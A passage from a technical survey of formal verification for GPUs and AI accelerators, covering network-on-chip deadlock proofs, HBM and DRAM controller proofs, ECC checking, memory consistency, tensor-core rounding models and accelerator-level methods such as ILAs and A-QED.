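In their presentation, Yeung and colleagues at Qualcomm say the company uses model checking at all three levels of cache in its mobile GPUs. The checks cover the read and write paths, prefetching, overlapping addresses and deadlock. They describe a problem with two clients that share a request queue. If one client already has too many outstanding requests, its next cache miss gets stuck in the shared queue and blocks the other client. The fix was to check for space before putting the request into the shared queue. The slides don't give the number of cache proofs that were complete.

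Model checkers have also verified the unit that transfers data for a Synopsys neural-network processor, and *Finding the Last Bug in a CNN DMA Unit* covers its formal sign-off. Each of these proofs concerns a single block, but whether several caches agree on the value of shared data depends on the whole memory system.

### NVIDIA's on-chip network, level by level

The most ambitious published verification of control logic in this area is NVIDIA's work on an on-chip network. Roy and colleagues describe the network as a mesh of at least 16 nodes. Each node contains three to nine switches, and each switch has many queues and many arbiters, which choose between competing packets. Some nodes connect to caches, others to memory or to other parts of the chip. Requests, responses and data travel separately.

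The engineers could not check deadlock and delivery on the whole design at once, so they divided the work into three main levels, with separate teams working in parallel.

| Level | What the tool analyses | What the engineers check |
|---|---|---|
| Mesh | A much smaller mesh, with simple models in place of complex units | Congestion, performance, progress |
| Node | The node's RTL, with simple models in place of the switches | Replies to requests, credits, data transfer, progress |
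| Switch | The switch's RTL, with fewer ports and credits and shorter bursts | Credits, data integrity, fairness, starvation |

The simple model of a switch keeps a count of the packets inside it for every pair of input and output. Roy and colleagues constrain it with a few rules:

- A packet can leave only if the count is above zero.
- The count never exceeds the sender's credits.
- If the count is above zero, a packet eventually leaves.
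- Packets for the same pair leave in the order they arrived, with their data unchanged.

The model is largely unconstrained apart from these rules. For example, it can hold a packet for any length of time or prioritise one input over another.

The tool assumes the rules when it verifies a node, and checks the same lines of SystemVerilog as assertions about the real RTL when it verifies a switch. The engineers also ran the rules as checks in simulations of the full design. Some rules were wrong at first, and both formal verification and simulation helped to correct them.

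Simulation can show that a rule is false but can't prove that it is true. It can't test the third rule, which the node's freedom from deadlock depends on, because that rule is a liveness property. Model checking the real switch can prove the rules, but Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the result may be bounded.

Replacing the switches made some nodes much smaller:

| Type of node | Registers with full switches | With switch models | With the switches simply removed |
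|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary | 19,000 | 11,000 | 10,000 |
| Bridge | 203,000 | 75,000 | 27,000 |
| Cache | 69,000 | 42,000 | 41,000 |
| Memory | 13,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The bridge node shrank by almost two-thirds, to 75,000 registers. About 48,000 of those appear to belong to the models, which have to store information about the packets in flight. A model meant to simplify the problem can therefore make up a large part of it. The switches, which the tool analysed separately, have about 1,300 to 6,200 registers each. All of these blocks are much smaller than one core of AMD's MI455X, estimated above to have four million flip-flops.

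For the nodes, Roy and colleagues report more than 1,300 constraints, more than 1,700 properties, and more than 80 issues that simulation was unlikely to find. These totals probably leave out much of the work, because a more detailed list has 12,108 constraints and 17,464 checks for the cache node alone. With so many constraints, testing the constraints is nearly as important as proving the properties.

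### A bug in taking turns

One issue was in a bridge node that receives responses on one channel and should share them equally between two output channels, 0 and 1. It did so when the traffic contained only packets of types A and B. When the tool added packets of type C, which had a different destination, every B packet went out on channel 1 and channel 0 stayed idle.

Roy and colleagues do not explain the cause, but a simple mistake would produce this pattern. Suppose the node switches to the other channel after every packet, even if the packet goes somewhere else:

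| Turn | Channel whose turn it is | Only A and B arrive | B and C arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A leaves on 0 | C goes elsewhere, 0 stays idle |
| 2 | 1 | B leaves on 1 | B leaves on 1 |
| 3 | 0 | A leaves on 0 | C goes elsewhere, 0 stays idle |
| 4 | 1 | B leaves on 1 | B leaves on 1 |

The node delivers every packet, so a test that checks only delivery would miss the bug. It reduces performance, and only for a certain mix of traffic. The engineers found it because they had specified that the two channels must share the load fairly.

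### What sign-off meant for the network

Roy and colleagues' goals for sign-off were to have all planned checks in place with no violations, coverage above 90 percent, and "70+%" for required proof depth. The last figure apparently means that up to 30 percent of the checks could stop short of the depth the engineers considered necessary. Roy and colleagues say the project was close to these targets and that final figures would follow.

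The mesh is the least certain part. A proof about a small mesh extends to the real one only if someone shows that size makes no difference, because a deadlock might involve a ring of more nodes than the small mesh contains. Likewise, a proof about a switch with fewer ports extends to the real switch only if someone shows that the number of ports makes no difference. Credits are less of a problem, because the tool could choose any limit up to a set maximum. The paper gives detailed results for the nodes and switches but none for the mesh. The engineers measured coverage at each level but did not combine the figures.

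This is good evidence that the nodes and switches have few remaining bugs of the kinds the engineers looked for, but it does not prove that the whole network delivers every packet.

### Deadlocks that span several blocks

Qualcomm and Oski had earlier used simple models of blocks to look for deadlocks in a wireless chip. In *Architectural Formal Verification of System-Level Deadlocks*, Munishwar, Zaman and colleagues report nine hard-to-find bugs, some of them found before the tool had analysed any RTL. They then had to show that the real blocks behave like the models. They used model checking for the more complicated blocks, including the main controller, but relied on simulation for most of the others.

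A GPU has so many complex blocks that writing an accurate model of each may take too long. *Mechanism to Generate FIFO VC Dependency Graph* (Chatterjee, Parsons and Dhodhi) describes a simulation method that NVIDIA uses instead. Each test blocks one queue for about 100,000 cycles and records which other queues stay occupied and don't drain. After millions of tests, the engineers have a map of which queues can block which others. A loop in the map is a possible deadlock, so they change the RTL to remove the loop.

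Late in one GPU project, the method found a loop between two units. One unit had a queue of memory barriers, which make a program wait until its earlier writes are complete, and the other had a queue of responses for the CPU. Blocking either queue eventually blocked the other. The method's main advantage over a test written for a particular deadlock is that engineers don't have to suspect the deadlock in advance. But a missing connection between two queues on the map may only mean that no test has triggered it yet, so the method can find deadlocks but can't prove that none remain.

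Larger proofs may be possible. Darbari and Xue report exhaustive proofs on complete meshes of FlooNoC, an open-source network, in *Why Your NoC Verification Strategy Must Consider Using Formal*. The largest was a four-by-four mesh, with 16 nodes and about 5.8 million gates. Their post is sponsored by Axiomise, which sells the tool they used, and a generated open-source mesh may be more regular than a network a company has adapted for one chip. Still, 16 nodes is the smallest number NVIDIA gives for its own mesh, so scaling the mesh down may not always be necessary.

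Proof assistants can also avoid the size limit. *Modular Deductive Verification of a GPU Hardware Implementation* (Lee, 2026) proves a small research GPU correct, including its warp scheduling. The theorem covers any number of warps per core that is a power of two greater than one, so Lee did not have to shrink the design for the proof to finish. Lee could build the GPU with the proof in mind, which engineers at AMD and NVIDIA could not do with their commercial designs.

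### GPUs with disabled units

Manufacturers often sell chips with some faulty units switched off. The schedulers and the network must then send work around those units, and each combination of disabled units is a slightly different design. If the two disabled cores on each compute die of the MI455X can be any of its 34, there are 561 combinations per die and about 10²² for a chip with eight dies.

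Qualcomm's engineers compare the versions with each other so that they don't have to verify each from the beginning (Jain and Tripathi, *Novel Formal Equivalence Approach to Verify Scalable Architecture in GPU*, 2025). For example, if a GPU has several identical units, of which at most one is disabled, they place two copies of the design side by side, with unit 3 disabled in one and unit 2 in the other. An extra layer stops traffic to the disabled units and gives unit 3 of the second copy the work that unit 2 does in the first. The tool then tries to prove that both copies always produce the same outputs. This is sequential equivalence checking, which can compare designs that don't hold the same values in the same registers.

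They divided the GPU into about 40 blocks and found seven bugs in the RTL and five in the specification. They report complete proofs for 75 percent of the blocks, and each of these proven blocks is a type that the GPU contains in several copies. The proofs did not finish for blocks that distribute traffic to those copies or collect it from them, although the tool still found bugs there. Mistakes seem most likely in these blocks because they have to route work around a missing unit.

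The method also depends on one version being correct, and Qualcomm tests that version by simulation.

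## Can the memory system and its HBM controllers be proved correct?

An HBM controller carries out the memory requests that arrive over the on-chip network. Much of a controller is ordinary digital logic, and researchers have proved small DDR3 and DDR4 controllers correct in a proof assistant. HBM controllers are larger and much faster, and their makers rely mostly on simulation. Even a correct controller would not by itself determine the order in which thousands of threads see each other's writes, because that order also depends on the cores, caches and network.

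### What an HBM controller does

HBM is a form of DRAM, which stores each bit in a cell as an electric charge that slowly leaks away. The cells lie in rows, and the rows form banks that can work in parallel. Before the controller can read or write, it must activate the right row, which copies that row into the bank's buffer. Each bank has only one buffer, so the controller must close the open row before it activates another in the same bank. It must also refresh every row regularly, before the charge is lost.

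JEDEC, the industry body that writes the memory standards, sets dozens of minimum delays between commands. *A formal framework to design and prove trustworthy memory controllers* (Malaquias, Asavoae and Brandner, 2023) lists the values for one DDR4 chip. The controller must wait at least 18 cycles between activating a row and reading from it, 39 between activating the row and closing it, and 18 between closing it and activating the next row in that bank. The data arrives 18 cycles after the read command and takes four cycles to transfer.

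Suppose a controller receives three reads from the same bank, for rows 5, 9 and 5. If it serves them in that order, it activates a row three times and finishes 154 cycles after the first activation. If it serves both reads of row 5 first, it finishes after 97 cycles. Fast controllers therefore reorder requests, but this can introduce errors. The read of row 9 may never be served if reads of row 5 keep arriving, or a read may wrongly overtake an earlier write to the same address.

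An HBM3 controller does this for up to 32 pseudo channels, which are slices of the memory that each have their own 16 to 64 banks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys Enables 5nm SoCs with HBM3*. Kumar (2026) reports in *Fast-Track Design Verification for AI Accelerators, GPUs & HPC Designs* that HBM4 allows up to 64 pseudo channels per stack.

### Where the logic ends

The physical interface, or PHY, sits between the controller and the stack and turns bits into voltages and back. Each HBM4 pin carries roughly 8 gigabits per second, so a bit lasts about 125 picoseconds. The PHY therefore has to tune when it samples each signal, a process called training. A model checker can verify the state machine that steps through the training sequence, but it can't prove that the chosen setting reads the voltage correctly, because that depends on noise, temperature and wiring, which RTL does not describe.

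The memory chips can also fail in ways that no logic proof covers. In *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (2023), Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues tested six HBM2 chips for errors in one row caused by accesses to another. Vulnerability varied considerably between chips and between channels in the same chip. The team also found defences that the manufacturer had not documented. HBM3 controllers can use information from the memory to decide when rows need extra refreshes, according to Synopsys' *What Designers Need to Know About HBM3*. Engineers can prove that the controller always issues these refreshes when its rule requires them, but they must take measurements to show that the rule protects a particular chip.

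### DRAM controllers in a proof assistant

The framework by Malaquias and colleagues, known as CoqDRAM, has a 554-line specification that lists proof obligations. Anyone who writes a controller in it must prove that the controller meets every one. For example, if *a* and *b* are activations of different banks and *a* comes first, then:

time(*a*) + *t*RRD ≤ time(*b*)

where *t*RRD is the minimum delay that JEDEC sets for such a pair. Other obligations forbid illegal sequences, such as reading from a row that is not open. A controller that never sent any commands would satisfy all of these rules, so the framework also requires the controller to serve every request within a bounded time.

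Malaquias and colleagues proved two controllers correct, one that serves requests in order of arrival and one that gives each core fixed time slots. The first controller takes 107 lines and its proof 2,515, while the second takes 224 lines and its proof 2,221. The timing values are symbols, so the proofs apply to any chip whose values satisfy the stated conditions.

Both controllers treat every request as if it needed a new row, so they gain nothing from a row that is already open. In a simulation with DDR3 memory and sequential accesses, they reached 434 and 800 megabytes per second, compared with 5,932 for a common high-performance policy that serves open rows first. The reordering that closes this gap is the hardest part to verify. The specification also covers only commands, not stored data, so it does not require a read to return the last value written. The 2023 version left out refresh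 as well.

The same researchers have since extended the method to hardware. They connected the framework to a generator that produces circuits with a proof of equivalence, and used the result inside an existing DDR4 controller, which they simulated and synthesised. The PHY ran at a quarter of the memory's clock speed and accepted four commands at a time, but the proved logic filled only the first slot. The minimum delays still held, but the researchers had to change the refresh proofs because refreshes must occur within a maximum delay. In *Leveraging Reusable Code and Proofs to Design Complex DRAM Controllers* (2024), Malaquias, Asavoae and Brandner made the proofs easier to reuse and applied them to a more complex controller, TDMShelve, which is designed to balance performance with isolation between cores.

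These controllers are still far from a production HBM4 design, though the number of channels may not be the main obstacle. Separate channels have their own command and data connections, so engineers could prove one channel correct and reuse the result for identical copies. They would still have to verify the scheduler, the refresh rules and any logic the pseudo channels share.

### Turning a memory standard into properties

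Model checking needs a list of properties, which JEDEC's documents do not provide. *DRAMPyML* (Christ, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rules are spread over timing diagrams, command tables and prose. Each standard includes a state diagram, but JEDEC acknowledges that the diagram is not fully correct, because it does not account for banks working in parallel.

Christ and colleagues describe the protocol as a Petri net, a graph in which tokens mark the current state and events move them. Activating a bank puts a token in a place called ACTIVE, and closing the bank removes it. The net blocks refresh while any bank has a token there. Other arcs block a command until the required delay has passed.

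A Petri net needs only a few places per bank, whereas a list of states grows exponentially. For *B* banks that share one set of power modes, Christ and colleagues count:

2ᴮ + 2ᴮ + 1 = 2ᴮ⁺¹ + 1 states

Each bank is open or closed, the memory can be in or out of power-down mode for any combination of open and closed banks, and there is one self-refresh state. This gives 513 states for the eight banks of DDR3 and 131,073 for the 16 of DDR4. By the same formula, 64 banks would give about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ states, without counting how long ago each command was sent.

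A program can translate such a net into SystemVerilog assertions, which a model checker then tries to prove on a controller's RTL. In *A Framework for Formal Verification of DRAM Controllers*, Steiner, Sudarshan and colleagues (2022) generated these assertions automatically from an earlier formal description of the protocol, to prove that a controller follows the standard or to find where it violates it. Formal verification can help even with very small controllers. ZipCPU (2019) describes how it revealed a rare case in which a simple, older type of DRAM controller might have accessed the wrong memory.

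The translation needs checking too. A sample assertion in *DRAMPyML* requires a bank to be already active when the controller activates it, but the net forbids activating an active bank.

Formal models also lag behind the standards. Ernst, a researcher at Normal Computing, writes that a single standard can contain hundreds of timing parameters, and that the specification nearly quadrupled in length from DDR4 to DDR5. DRAMBench, an open collection of protocol models he describes, includes HBM2 but not HBM3 or HBM4. Its developers hold back newer standards to test AI systems on them. In *Autoformalizing Memory Specifications with Agents* (2026), AI agents read a JEDEC standard and a vendor's datasheet, write a Petri net and revise it until it passes a set of checks. The paper leaves automatically extracting timing values and commands to future work.

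Commercial tools are more up to date, but most of them only test. Synopsys sells simulation checks of protocol and timing for HBM3 and HBM4 controllers and PHYs. Rambus tests its HBM4 controller with a similar product from Siemens, according to Verification Academy's *Verifying the Next Generation High Bandwidth Memory Controllers*. Cadence's checkers for various JEDEC memory protocols work in its Jasper model checker as well as in simulation. Engineers have also used formal tools, alongside simulation, on some of the logic around HBM, including circuits that spread addresses across channels and route requests around defective memory layers.

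### Proving error correction

Error correction is one part of the memory system that engineers can specify completely in a few lines. An error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra check bits with each word. In the usual code, any two valid words differ in at least four bits. If one bit flips, the stored word is one bit away from the original and at least three from every other valid word, so the circuit can restore the original. If two bits flip, another valid word may be as close as the original, so the circuit can only report an error.

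Yeung and colleagues describe a reusable proof kit that Qualcomm applies to the ECC logic in its GPUs. The tool places a plain memory next to the same memory with ECC logic around it and gives both the same reads and writes. In the copy with ECC, it flips bits as they leave the memory, among the data bits, the check bits or both. The engineers then ask it to prove the following:

| Bits flipped | Data from the memory with ECC | Error signals |
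|---|---|---|
| None | Same as the plain memory | No error |
| One | Same as the plain memory | Error corrected |
| Two | Not compared | Error detected |

The row without flipped bits matters because faulty ECC logic could damage good data or raise false alarms.

A 64-bit word with eight check bits has 72 possible single-bit flips and 2,556 possible double-bit flips. Each can happen to any of 2⁶⁴ data values, which is far too many cases to simulate. But these codes use only exclusive-or operations, so the checks that fail depend on which bits flipped and not on the data. This makes the problem much easier for a solver. The kit also handles one memory at a time and replaces its storage with a simpler model. Engineers can reuse the kit for memories with different sizes and numbers of ports.

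Qualcomm's slides also require the logic to detect every error of more than two bits, but the proofs they describe cover only one- and two-bit errors. An ordinary code of this kind can't detect every larger error, because three flipped bits can leave a word one bit away from the wrong valid word, and the circuit will then "correct" it to the wrong data. HBM3 controllers can include the same kind of code, according to Design & Reuse, so a similar proof should work for them.

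### When every block is correct and the order is still wrong

A program with many threads can also depend on the order in which accesses to different addresses take effect. In the earlier RISC-V example, a core could read the new *y* but the old *x* because the cores may reorder their accesses. This can happen even when neither core reorders its accesses. Suppose that *x* and *y* both start at 0 and are stored in memory managed by different HBM controllers, with no caches. Thread 1 writes a result to *x* and then sets *y* to 1 to signal that the result is ready, while thread 2 reads *y* and then *x*.

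| Step | Event | *x* in memory | *y* in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thread 1 sends *x* = 1, which gets stuck on a busy route | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Thread 1 sends *y* = 1, which arrives at once | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Thread 2 reads *y* and gets 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Thread 2 reads *x* by a clear route and gets 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | The write to *x* arrives | 1 | 1 |

Thread 2 has read the signal but got the old result. Yet both cores sent their requests in program order, the network delivered every packet and kept packets between the same two points in order, and each controller returned the last value it had received. This could therefore happen even if each block had been proved correct separately.

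Whether this outcome is a bug depends on the memory consistency model, the rules for the ordering and visibility of accesses to shared memory (Manerkar, 2018, *Automated Full-Stack Memory Model Verification with the Check suite*). The RISC-V rules allow it unless the program contains fences, instructions that make a thread's earlier accesses take effect before its later ones. With a fence between the two writes, thread 1's core must wait for an acknowledgement of the write to *x* before it sends the write to *y*.

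Whether that works depends on what the acknowledgement means. If the network acknowledges a write as soon as it accepts the packet, the core will send *y* = 1 too early and the same failure will occur. Engineers could still prove that the core waits for every acknowledgement and that the network acknowledges every packet it accepts. The two specifications differ on what an acknowledgement means, so engineers can find the mistake only by checking them together.

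Lee's research GPU has a real case of this kind. One warp loads a value from memory and then writes to a control register, which is separate from memory. Another warp reads the register and then stores to the same memory location. The load can return the second warp's new value while the register read returns the first warp's, although no interleaving of the four instructions produces both results. This happens because register requests and memory requests take different paths and can overtake each other.

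Lee specified the core and the memory system separately, stated which requests may overtake which, and then combined the two specifications. Lee proved that programs behave as if the GPU executed one instruction at a time, unless they write to control registers while several warps are active. But the GPU has only one core and no data cache, so most of the ordering problems of a large accelerator don't arise.

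### Checking RTL against a memory model

NVIDIA has published a formal memory model for PTX, the instruction set that its compilers produce before the final machine code. A PTX fence can apply to the threads of one block, the whole GPU or the whole system. A fence for one block may need only the core's own memory, while a fence for the whole GPU has to take effect at a level that all cores share, so the hardware must implement each kind correctly. The model defines which results a program may get. A hardware proof needs that definition as its specification, but the model does not show that any chip obeys it.

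RTLCheck, one of the tools in the Check suite, takes a small test program, called a litmus test, and turns the ordering rules for that program into SystemVerilog assertions about the Verilog design. A model checker then tries to prove them. Other tools in the suite draw a graph with an arrow from each event to any event that must come later. In the example above, with a fence in each thread, the arrows would run from the write of *x* to the write of *y*, then to the read of *y*, then to the read of *x*. A final arrow would run back to the write of *x*, because thread 2 read the old value. No event can come before itself, so the loop shows that the rules forbid this result.

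A completed proof of a litmus test covers every possible timing of that program, which simulation can't do. But it covers only that program, whereas Lee and Kang's theorem about out-of-order cores applies to all programs.

Simulation is particularly difficult when threads race to use the same memory location, because a reference model can't predict which value a read will return. In *SIMT-Aware Lockstep Verification*, Moussa, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) address this on the open-source Vortex GPU by supplying the reference model with load values in a second pass. All 5,432 instruction results they compared in such programs then matched. This appears to test how the cores used the loaded values more than whether the memory system was allowed to return them.

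### Cache coherence

Caches add another difficulty because several cores may hold copies of the same data. A coherence protocol ensures that all cores see writes to each location in the same order, usually by letting only one cache write to it at a time. The hard cases occur when messages cross, such as when one cache requests write permission while another, which already has it, is sending the data back to memory. Yeung and colleagues put coherence in the highest of five levels of formal verification, above the sign-off of single blocks such as cache controllers.

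Malaquias and colleagues describe Hemiola, a framework built in Coq, as a method for proving that a coherence protocol is serialisable. In a serialisable protocol, overlapping requests have the same effect as if the protocol had handled them one at a time, so designers can reason about one request at a time instead of every possible overlap.

Researchers have also used the proof assistant Isabelle to model the coherence protocol of CXL, a standard for connecting processors, accelerators and memory. They proved a coherence property of the model and found ambiguous or wrong passages in the standard, some of which could have led to incoherent data. The proof covers only the protocol, so a company that builds a CXL device would still have to prove that its RTL follows the protocol.

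## What would a whole accelerator be proved against, and has one been verified?

Most proofs about accelerators check one part of a chip against a specification, such as a C program for a dot product or timing rules for memory commands. A proof about a whole accelerator needs a specification of everything that software can observe. Lee's single-core research GPU has such a specification, but most commercial accelerators lack a complete public one that a proof could use. No published proof covers a whole commercial accelerator.

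### Why CPUs have a target and accelerators often don't

A CPU maker has to publish its instruction set, because other companies write compilers and operating systems for it and expect old programs to run on new chips. People outside the company can turn that document into a formal specification and prove designs against it. The CHERIoT-Ibex team could start from an existing specification in Sail, and anyone can prove a different RISC-V core against the same basic rules.

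Most accelerator makers put a compiler between the programmer and the hardware. NVIDIA documents a virtual instruction set called PTX, which the program ptxas translates into SASS, the instructions the GPU executes. SASS changes from one generation to the next, and NVIDIA publishes no specification of it (Valpey, Li and colleagues, 2025, *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication*). If a program contains no SASS for the GPU it runs on, the driver translates its PTX, so old programs keep working. A theorem that an NVIDIA GPU implements PTX would have to cover the translator as well as the hardware, and the hardware part of the proof would need a specification of SASS.

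The translator, ptxas, can change the results. One PTX instruction for multiplying small matrices runs on the tensor cores of NVIDIA's Volta and Turing GPUs, but for the next generation, Ampere, ptxas turns it into a series of ordinary multiply-adds, which round differently.

AMD publishes manuals for its machine instructions, so its designs could be proved against a specification closer to the hardware. But *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) reports that the details of AMD's matrix multipliers are undocumented. Many other AI chips have no public instruction set, and customers can program them only through the maker's compiler and libraries. Even for open-source accelerators, *TensorLift* describes the necessary information as scattered across RTL, informal documents and the designers' own knowledge.

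A company can still write a private specification and prove its chip against it. That would find bugs, but nobody outside the company would know what it had proved.

### What does a tensor core compute?

The PTX manual, as quoted by Valpey and colleagues, states that for tensor-core instructions the "accumulation order, rounding, and handling of subnormal inputs is unspecified." A tensor core that added its terms in a different order on every run would satisfy that description. Real tensor cores behave the same way each time, and programmers can't change that behavior. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) explains that software chooses how to combine the results of many matrix instructions but can't change the order of addition inside one.

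Researchers have therefore worked out the arithmetic by experiment. Valpey and colleagues wrote formulas for several ways in which a tensor core might work, used a solver to find inputs on which two of the formulas give different results, and ran those inputs on GPUs. For one such input, 2 − 2⁻⁴⁰, the GPUs returned exactly 2. Earlier researchers had concluded that tensor cores round towards zero, which would have given 2 − 2⁻²³, the nearest FP32 number below 2.

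The explanation is that the hardware drops bits before it adds. For FP16 inputs, an NVIDIA tensor core does the following:

1. It multiplies each pair of inputs exactly.
2. It finds the largest exponent among the products and the accumulator.
3. It shifts all the other terms right to match that exponent, and discards any bits that fall beyond a fixed number of places.
4. It adds all the terms at once and converts the total to the output format.

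In the example, the shift pushes 2⁻⁴⁰ out of range, so the circuit subtracts zero from 2.

The number of places and the number of products in one sum differ between generations. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) determined both for 11 NVIDIA GPUs, and Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani did the same for AMD. *Hawkeye* (2026) separately found the same widths for Ampere (the A100's generation) and its successor Hopper (the H100's). The last three columns show the effect by applying the published models to small sums that start from an accumulator of 1. Here *u* is 2⁻²³, the gap between 1 and the next larger FP32 number.

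| GPU | Products per sum | Binary places kept | Final rounding | 1 + *u*/2 + *u*/2 | 1 + four times *u*/4 | 1 + three times *u*/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 | 4 | 23 | Drops extra bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| NVIDIA A100 | 8 | 24 | Drops extra bits | 1 + *u* | 1 | 1 |
| NVIDIA H100, B200 | 16 | 25 | Drops extra bits | 1 + *u* | 1 + *u* | 1 |
| AMD MI100 | 4 | All | To nearest | 1 + *u* | 1 + *u* | 1 + *u* |
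| AMD MI300 | 8 | 24 for the products, up to 32 when adding the accumulator | To nearest | 1 + *u* | 1 + *u* | 1 + *u* |

The exact answers are 1 + *u*, 1 + *u* and 1 + ¾*u*. No public document specifies which answer these GPUs should give, so none of them is faulty. But a designer who tried to verify an H100 tensor core against a model of the A100's would immediately get a counterexample.

Some of the findings would surprise anyone writing the specification from first principles. On the V100, two pairs of inputs with the same product can lead to different results. If one product is 2.25 and two others are 2⁻²³, the tensor core returns 2.25 + 2⁻²² when the 2.25 comes from 1.5 × 1.5, but only 2.25 when it comes from 1 × 2.25. The tensor core doesn't normalise products before aligning them, so 1.5 × 1.5 has a smaller exponent than 1 × 2.25, and the shift doesn't discard the small terms. On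 AMD's MI300, reversing the sign of every FP8 product can change the magnitude of the result as well as its sign. Two neighbouring products of 1 and ¾*u* add up to 1, but −1 and −¾*u* add up to −(1 + *u*), because one step always rounds downwards.

Even a single GPU can have two kinds of FP8 arithmetic. On the H100, one PTX instruction uses the FP8 circuits, which keep 13 binary places, while another converts the FP8 inputs to FP16 and runs them through the FP16 circuits, which keep 25.

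These models are executable and precise enough for a proof, but they rest on a finite number of tests. A user of the NVIDIA models reported a mismatch that led Khattak and Mikaitis to a special rule for very small products. One version of the MI300 model matched the hardware on a million random FP16 inputs, but a mismatch appeared in a later run of 1.25 million. The final version matched on ten million. From this, Khattak and colleagues calculate, with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, that the model fails on at most about 1.4 in a million inputs drawn the same way. Intel's engineers have found some arithmetic bugs that are far rarer than that, so a model tested this much could still be wrong in places that matter to a proof.

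Some of these questions are hard to settle with formal tools too. A sum of five terms needs three extra bits for carries. Earlier tests had shown only two in use on Volta, and the solver cvc5 took 73 seconds to find inputs that reveal the third. For the nine-term sum on Ampere, which should need four extra bits, neither cvc5 nor z3 found an answer in six hours.

Vendors don't have this difficulty, because their engineers know what they meant to build and already write C reference models for it. An outsider's model is also a weak target for a proof because it describes what the hardware does. An accurate model of the V100 would include any arithmetic bug in the V100.

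### Models of whole accelerators

Arithmetic is only part of an accelerator's specification. An instruction-level abstraction (ILA) describes a complete accelerator the way an instruction set describes a CPU. It lists the state visible to software and its initial values, defines how the hardware fetches and recognises each instruction, and gives a function for how each instruction updates the state. Many accelerators don't fetch instructions, so the ILA treats each command at the accelerator's interface as an instruction.

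Xing, Huang and colleagues built an ILA of NVIDIA GPUs at the PTX level in *A Formal Instruction-Level GPU Model for Scalable Verification* (2018). It has one copy of the state per thread, plus rules for how threads wait for each other. At a barrier, for example, a counter goes up each time a thread arrives, and no thread may continue until the counter equals the number of threads in the block. For ordinary instructions, Xing and colleagues wrote templates of the functions, and a tool filled in the gaps by running instructions on a Tesla K20 GPU and recording the results.

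The model was built to find data races in programs, and it is too loose to verify hardware against. A load may return any value, except where threads use memory to synchronise. Floating-point operations are uninterpreted functions, which means the model requires only that equal inputs give equal outputs, so a GPU that always computed 2 + 2 as 5 would fit it.

An ILA can also serve as the meeting point between a compiler and the hardware, as the function Next did for Silver. Gaonkar, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators*, start from an ILA and prove that a compiler uses the accelerator correctly. Their main example is a linear layer, a common step in AI models. For every input *t* and output *j*, it computes:

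out(*t*, *j*) = Σᵢ W(*j*, *i*) × X(*t*, *i*) + B(*j*)

To run this on FlexASR, an open-source accelerator, the host processor sends several commands to set sizes and addresses, then one to start the calculation. A wrong size in any of them gives wrong results even if the hardware is correct. The proof is difficult because the start command alone sets off 27 hardware loops, and the accelerator splits, rearranges and duplicates the data in its buffers. Model checkers that copy the logic once for each step run out of time or memory before they reach the end of the calculation.

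Gaonkar and colleagues' framework, Bolt, joins the formula and the hardware model into one program. The user first rewrites the formula so that its loops line up with those in the hardware, then describes where the hardware keeps each number. The solver z3 checks that the formula and the hardware model match throughout the program. The combined program for the linear layer has 29 loops, nested up to seven deep, and Gaonkar and colleagues know of no earlier equivalence tool that has handled one so complex. A person has to guide the proof, and the sizes must be fixed because solvers are poor at multiplying unknown quantities.

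Bolt takes the ILA as given. If someone also proved that FlexASR's RTL implements the same ILA, the two results would link the layer's formula to the circuit.

### Checking a design against itself

Engineers can find many bugs without any specification of the results. A-QED, short for Accelerator Quick Error Detection, asks a model checker to find two identical inputs for which the accelerator gives different outputs. Chattopadhyay, Lonsing and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Hardware Accelerator Verification using A-QED with Functional Decomposition*, express the requirement roughly like this:

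same input and same settings ⇒ same output

Settings are stored values that should affect the result, such as the key in an encryption unit. Suppose an accelerator fails to clear its accumulator between jobs. The first time it multiplies 3 by 5 it returns 15, and the second time it returns 30. The tool reports the difference without being given the right answer. But if the accelerator returns 16 every time, the tool reports no error. It will also miss the first bug if an engineer mistakenly lists the old accumulator value as a setting, because the two runs then have different settings and their results are allowed to differ.

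A separate check requires a reply within a fixed number of cycles. To catch consistent errors, A-QED needs a third check, that each operation gives the right result for all data from at least one starting state. Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that if the result is right from one starting state and does not depend on the starting state, it is always right. The third check needs a specification, which for a tensor core must cover the undocumented rounding. This check is still easier than an ordinary proof, which has to show that the result is right from every state.

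The original A-QED could not handle large designs. On NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source deep-learning accelerator with about 16 million gates, it had not finished after 12 hours. The 2021 version divides an accelerator into stages and checks each one separately for consistency. The requirement is the same for every stage, so nobody has to write new properties. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested it on 109 faulty versions of various accelerators, some with up to 200 million gates. It found every bug that simulation had found. It took at most half an hour on the largest designs, and the work for the large industrial ones took one person-month instead of nine.

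That is a good record for finding bugs, but it does not prove that the corrected designs have none. Most of the consistency checks ran on C or C++ descriptions, some of which the team had converted from Verilog, and the strongest form of the check timed out on 62 stages. A-QED also suits accelerators that take in a job and return a result. On a GPU, where threads can read almost anything other threads have written, the "settings" could include the whole memory.

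### Two partial proofs

An Intel project came fairly close to covering a complete commercial block. Satish's *Challenges of Formal Verification on Deep learning Hardware accelerator* describes a configurable accelerator in a larger chip for running AI models. The accelerator has tiles of processing elements, memories for the inputs, weights and results, and controllers that move data between them.

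| Part | Bugs found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Control unit | 7 | Full proof |
| Control state machine | 5 | Full proof |
| Multiply-accumulate units | 11 | Bounded |
| Data path | 8 | Bounded |
| External interface | 7 | Full proof |

The engineers then wrote properties for the whole accelerator. To make these proofs feasible, they disconnected the memories and the parts they had already verified, so the top-level properties test how the parts work together more than what the accelerator computes. For the arithmetic, they edited the reference model to match the RTL and removed some bits from wide data paths. They also kept running simulations, though fewer than before. Satish reports no theorem that a given set of commands produces the right output for a neural network layer.

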